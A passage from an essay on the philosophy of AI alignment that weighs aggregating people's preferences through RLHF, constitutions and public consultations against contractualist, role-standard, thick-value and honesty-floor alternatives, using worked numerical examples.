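These losses are not from RLHF itself, which behaves this way only if raters always choose consistently and each provides the same share of the labels for every question. But they suggest that the theory's worst cases, in which a random person could lose nearly everything, are unusual.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated how each of the 2,387 people would fare with answers from language models. Under RLHF, some would do worse than if the model had picked between the two answers at random. The same was true when they maximised the sum of utilities, so this harm is not peculiar to RLHF. A rule that guaranteed everyone at least a minimum removed the worst outcomes but lowered the average, mostly because meeting the wishes of a small number of people left everyone else worse off. A utilitarian would accept the harm to those few, while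 someone who cares about the worst-off would accept the lower average.

### Written principles and public consultations

Raters are only one source of an AI system's values, and they may be applying a company's instructions instead of expressing their own preferences. Some developers write down principles and train models to follow them. In Anthropic's version, *constitutional AI*, an AI model does much of the raters' work by comparing answers against a list of principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the early list drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and on the work of AI laboratories. It represented other cultures through instructions such as choosing the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience.

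In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers combined the most widely supported statements into a public constitution. About half of its ideas and values overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to its own constitution.

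In 2025, OpenAI ran a consultation that covered a wider geographic area but didn't include more people. It asked just over 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible answers to contentious prompts, and compared their judgements with its *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they didn't.

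Both companies let the public amend a text the company had written, and the amendments they adopted were modest. The original texts may already have been close to what people want, or people may tend to endorse principles that sound sensible. The PRISM replies give some support to the second explanation, since nearly everyone who mentioned truthfulness favoured it but they disagreed about what it requires. Agreement with a document is also weak evidence about how the model behaves. The 2023 exercise is more informative here because Anthropic trained a model on the result and measured how its behaviour differed.

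Both companies' documents rank the parties whose instructions a model should follow, and neither tells it to satisfy the preferences of humanity as a whole. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that build products with Claude, and then to users. It also asks Claude to consider the interests of other people its actions affect, and to be even-handed on divisive political questions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses, then instructions from users, and then default behaviour that any of them can change.

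These systems are therefore closer to Russell's loyal robot than to his impartial one. Within limits that the company sets, a user's preferences count for a great deal in her own conversation. Other people's preferences enter mainly through those limits, so the main social aggregation happens when the company chooses them, with some advice from the public. The limits still leave many questions open. For example, nearly everyone supports telling the truth, but that principle doesn't settle whether a model should tell a worried parent what most experts think about vaccines or list everything people have claimed about them.

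## Should AI aim at aggregate preferences at all?

Several philosophers and AI researchers think that AI should not aim at society's combined views at all. If they are right, a company that trains AI on people's judgements would not solve the problem by finding a fairer way to combine them. To judge their alternatives, we first need to know why anyone wants AI to follow those combined views.

Seth Baum lists three justifications for aiming AI at aggregate preferences. The *procedural* justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so it would be unfair for a few designers to impose their own ethics on everyone else. The *abstention* justification is that designers may prefer to leave ethical questions to society rather than work through them themselves. The *wise crowd* justification is that combining many people's views is likely to give better answers than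 relying on one person's.

Abstention fails because designers can't hand over the decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. The other two justifications can favor different systems. The claim that crowds reach better answers needs a test of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, or it means only that the crowd approves of its own views. That test has to be a moral view that someone chose in advance, which the procedural justification was supposed to prevent. Suppose an AI medical assistant trained on the views of 50 nurses saves more lives than one trained on the views of 10,000 members of the public. If saving lives is the test, the larger crowd was less wise, but the public can still complain that nobody gave them a say.

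Giving people a say in an AI's values can also go badly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from anyone who wrote to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene by writing to it often. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

A preference consequentialist has openly chosen a moral view in advance, so the conflict between the justifications isn't a problem for her. But she can't claim that her AI imposes nothing on people who reject that view.

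Her critics may still have to combine people's views to choose or interpret their own standards. They also have to decide what a machine should do when most people are well informed and still want something those standards forbid. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, observes that popular support doesn't make a discriminatory policy just, but that people may accuse a model of failing to represent human values if it resists popular prejudice.

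### Principles that people could fairly accept

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is not to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He draws on John Rawls's point that reasonable people still disagree about values after sharing their evidence and arguments. Even someone who had discovered the true theory couldn't convince everyone, and building it into a powerful technology would let some people dominate others. The same argument applies to preference utilitarianism, because a woman who believes that God's commands outweigh what anyone wants has not agreed to a machine that treats her faith as one preference among billions.

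Gabriel looks instead for principles that people with different values could each accept for their own reasons, and he considers three ways to find them. One is to start from what people already agree on, such as human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights reduce harm. But the rights with the widest support, such as the right not to suffer violence, only rule out certain actions and don't give a machine any goals. Rights to health care or education would give it goals, but fewer people accept them. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were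 underrepresented.

The second way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would probably want humans to be able to control it. More tentatively, he suggests they might require it to benefit the worst-off most. But Harsanyi's impartial observer doesn't know who she will be either, and Neuman points out that she arrives at utilitarianism, because she maximises expected utility instead of judging by the worst position. The veil doesn't settle which of these ways of choosing is right, so it doesn't show that fair principles are an alternative to adding up preferences.

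The third way is for people to discuss principles and vote on them. Gabriel thinks this could give the principles a legitimacy they would otherwise lack, but he acknowledges that the paradoxes of voting may return. They can return even if everyone agrees on the principle. Suppose a panel of three agrees that an assistant should answer a request if, and only if, the request is both lawful and harmless. They then consider a particular request:

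| Panellist | Is it lawful? | Is it harmless? | Should the assistant answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leon | Yes | No | No |
| Sara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each condition and then applies the principle, the assistant answers. If it votes directly on the request, the assistant refuses. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. The agreed principle doesn't determine which procedure to use, so the designers have to choose.

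Gabriel says developers may need to build in limits that prevent oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices. The natural justification is that the victims could not fairly be expected to accept such practices. A defender of aggregation can reply that this depends on whose acceptance matters. A slaveholder could veto abolition if everyone had to accept it, and limiting the test to reasonable people requires someone to decide that the slaveholder is unreasonable, which is a decision about standing. Still, Gabriel's approach protects a small group from a large majority whose members each gain a little from harming it, which counting everyone's preferences may not do.

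### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone cares about. Suppose a passenger prefers a taxi driver who keeps to the speed limit, because she thinks drivers should put others at risk only when lives depend on it. A system that records only her preference, without her reason for it, might wrongly infer that she wants ambulances to drive slowly too.

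They think this also explains what raters do in RLHF. Developers usually ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is truthful or harmless. A rater who dislikes poetry can still say which of two sonnets is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *goodness-of-a-kind* judgement. They conclude that developers already train models to meet standards such as helpfulness, even though the developers describe this as alignment with human preferences.

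If they are right, disagreement between raters means something different. Suppose 60 raters consider an answer harmless and 40 consider it harmful. If the ratings are preferences, the answer suits 60 people. If they are judgements about whether the answer meets a standard, the 40 may be right, and developers should find out who knows more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, for example, choosing raters from the people a kind of content is most likely to harm, because they tend to know more about its effects.

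This account fits hired raters with written criteria better than it fits ordinary users. Someone who gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up for flattering her probably isn't applying a standard of good assistance. Raters may also interpret the same standard differently. If one takes "harmful" to mean physically dangerous and another includes insults, a reward model fitted to both raters' judgments still aggregates two standards.

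Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow standards that suit its role, rather than aggregate preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. It should not assume it knows for certain what its user wants. If she is choosing between two careers that she can't compare, it should help her understand them without pretending to know which is better. It should let her values change without manipulating her, and it should refuse to help her harm others. The assistant still has to learn her preferences, but satisfying them is only part of its job.

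The people a system affects should negotiate these standards. This makes the proposal a form of *contractualism*, the view that principles get their authority from an agreement that people have made or would make under fair conditions. It has practical advantages. People who would never agree on a ranking of all possible worlds can agree on traffic rules, and nobody has to trust a developer to be impartially benevolent. A machine also has much less to work out if it follows a limited set of norms than if it infers billions of people's preferences.

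People may not agree on which norms an AI system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can use its own norms. Where the effects are serious, they hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They also suggest using norms that people *would* agree on, which avoids much of the effort of actual negotiation.

But what people would agree on depends on where the bargaining starts. Suppose readers would gain 100 units from a model that can write stories based on copyrighted books, and writers would lose 30. If the model needs the writers' consent, and the two sides split the net gain of 70 equally, the readers pay the writers 65. If anyone may copy freely unless the writers pay them to stop, the writers won't pay the 100 it would take, so they lose 30. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require a fair starting point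 and mention several theories of what makes one fair, but they don't choose between them. A contractualist therefore has to choose a starting point, much as an aggregator has to choose how much weight to give each person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto here, even if most people would enjoy the stories. On this view, when a well-informed majority wants something the standard forbids, the majority loses if the minority has a reasonable objection. A defender of aggregation will reply that readers have objections too. Deciding that the writers' objection is the reasonable one involves comparing what each side stands to lose, unless writers have a right to their work that doesn't depend on such comparisons.

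### Richer models of value

Better standards for individual systems may not help much if the companies that run them have bad goals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection turns into engagement figures for a recommendation system, then daily active users for the company, and then quarterly revenue for investors. The paper proposes that AI systems and institutions share *thick models of value*, which would represent what people care about and why.

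They argue that preference rankings leave out too much. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Like other critics of filtered preferences, they add that correcting for addiction or ignorance requires judgements that can't be derived from the ranking. Researchers also need some idea of people's values before they can ask useful questions. There are infinitely many pairs of options to compare, and only someone who already understands integrity would know to ask about a choice between honesty and kindness.

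Rankings also omit reasons. One person may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity. They can examine each other's reasons and perhaps change their minds, but their rankings only record that they disagree. Edelman and colleagues think written principles aren't enough either, because plain text doesn't specify how values relate to one another. They give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

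A thick model is supposed to restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should have, much as grammar restricts sentences without prescribing what to say. For example, when someone asks an assistant about health, it might find out that she wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

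An aggregator can welcome all this as a better way of finding out what each person wants. But it doesn't show how to combine what different people want. If the free-speech dispute continues after everyone has heard the others' reasons, a platform still has to decide whether to remove the post.

Aggregation also enters earlier, in deciding what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from addictions, fads and mere tastes, and describe values as things that "most people would recognize as legitimate". In a society where most people regard same-sex love as a sickness, this test could classify a gay couple's love as a compulsion, while a preference ranking would at least record that they want to be together.

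Edelman and colleagues also object that preference models represent society's rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change in what people prefer. This is fair criticism of a model that only compares what the majority wanted before and after abolition. But a preference consequentialist counts the enslaved people's preferences at both times, so she can explain why abolition was an improvement without a thick model.

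The thick model may be less help when a community still endorses an oppressive norm after careful reflection. It could reveal that the norm conflicts with the community's other values, but if there is no conflict, a method that leaves the choice of values open has no obvious basis for forbidding the norm.

### A floor that preferences can't override

*Position* argues that AI should meet some standards whatever people prefer. The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's real problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do this, and if no useful answer satisfies all three, it should refuse. Within these limits, it can adapt to local customs and reasonable differences in values, for example by giving career advice that takes family obligations seriously.

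The case for these standards is that developers can check them against something other than approval. They can test accuracy by checking whether a model's forecasts come true, and honesty by checking whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. *Position* treats honesty as a limit, not as one good to weigh against others, because a system that optimized only for results would learn to tell useful lies. For example, it might exaggerate a treatment's chances of success if that made patients more likely to continue the treatment.

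*Position* also argues that negotiation can't replace a floor, because people who accept corruption may negotiate standards that permit it. It cites one survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable, and another in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. But someone who hates paying bribes could still agree with the second statement. These figures are weak evidence that people prefer corrupt societies, and *Position* itself describes tolerance of corruption as a rational adaptation to bad institutions.

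An aggregator can therefore oppose helping with corruption without adopting a floor. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, and each can gain 3 units by using a family connection, but each use makes every other applicant lose 0.1 units. Every applicant wants an AI assistant's help in using her own connection. But if the assistant helps everyone, each applicant gains 3 units and loses 9.9, for a net loss of 6.9. All 100 would prefer a world in which it refuses everyone, so an assistant that compared whole worlds by people's preferences, rather than granting each request, would refuse.

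Cruel practices are a harder test for both sides. *Position* reports that about 30% of adults worldwide, including majorities in some countries, think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. It uses such figures to argue that AI shouldn't simply reproduce local values. Yet accuracy, honesty and lawfulness don't clearly forbid these practices. An accurate assistant would tell a parent that hitting children harms their development, but if the parent already knows this and the law allows it, none of the three limits gives the assistant a reason to refuse to help. Lawfulness may even favour a government that prosecutes gay people, because the paper defines it as the predictable and impartial application of rules, and a government can apply a cruel law that way. The three limits therefore protect much better against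 a majority that wants fraud than against one that wants cruelty. A preference consequentialist can count the preferences of the child and the gay couple, but she can't promise that they will always outweigh everyone else's.

The floor needs interpretation too. European law gives people a right to have search engines remove some true information about them. *Position* allows a model to leave out this information if it discloses the legal restriction where it can, but never to assert something false. It also lets a model write a persuasive sales pitch as long as the model doesn't invent a testimonial. It accepts that how strictly developers enforce honesty depends partly on what users will tolerate. Competence raises a larger question, because someone has to choose which results matter. A school could judge an assistant's advice by its students' later earnings, their independence or their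 contribution to civic life. The paper leaves this choice to the user, but a school's assistant serves students, parents, teachers and taxpayers, who may all want different things.

The paper's first defence of the floor is that it reflects what people aspire to when they think carefully about the AI they would want. An aggregator can reply that the floor is then an informed preference. The second defence is that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, which also gives a preference consequentialist good reason to want them.

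### Are agreed norms justified by the preferences they serve?

A preference utilitarian can make a similar reply to all her critics. She can agree that a machine should follow negotiated norms, use only honest methods and never try to maximise total satisfaction, and still hold that these rules are good because people get more of what they want when machines follow them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly support her, since they also distinguish the rule a machine uses from the standard that justifies it. They say that a veto for copyright holders could be a policy that everyone would prefer on reflection, and that rule consequentialism might justify contractualist principles more generally. But they think contractualism is appealing because it doesn't need a single scale for ranking all consequences, which people will probably never agree on.

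The preference utilitarian can answer that she often doesn't need a complete scale. Traffic rules, for example, make nearly everyone better off, however we compare their gains. She can also explain when people should change a norm, and why the change matters to those who can't negotiate. Caged hens and future generations can't take part, and poor people may have to accept whatever the others offer. A contractualist can appoint representatives for them, but needs some account of what they are owed to judge whether the representatives did well.

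The two views can disagree when a norm protects one person but leaves many others worse off. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and could improve its advice to 999 of them by revealing the other user's private messages. Each of the 999 would gain 1 unit, and the other user would lose 400, for a net gain of 599 units. A preference utilitarian can reply that if assistants did this, people would stop confiding in them. If each user lost 2 units as a result, the total loss would be 2,000, and a rule of confidentiality would be better. But if each user lost only 0.3 units, the total loss would be 300, and preference utilitarianism would permit the disclosure.

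A contractualist who compares people's objections one at a time weighs a loss of 400 against a gain of 1, and forbids the disclosure in both cases. But the same comparison would forbid a vaccine that spares 999 people a mild fever and makes one person seriously ill. The contractualist can allow the vaccine by judging each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. But this reasoning also allows the disclosure if the assistant chooses its victim at random, because each user's prospects then improve by about 0.3 units, even after the loss of trust. To allow the vaccine and forbid the disclosure, the contractualist has to explain why betraying someone's confidence is worse than exposing her to a risk of illness, even when the same amount is at stake.
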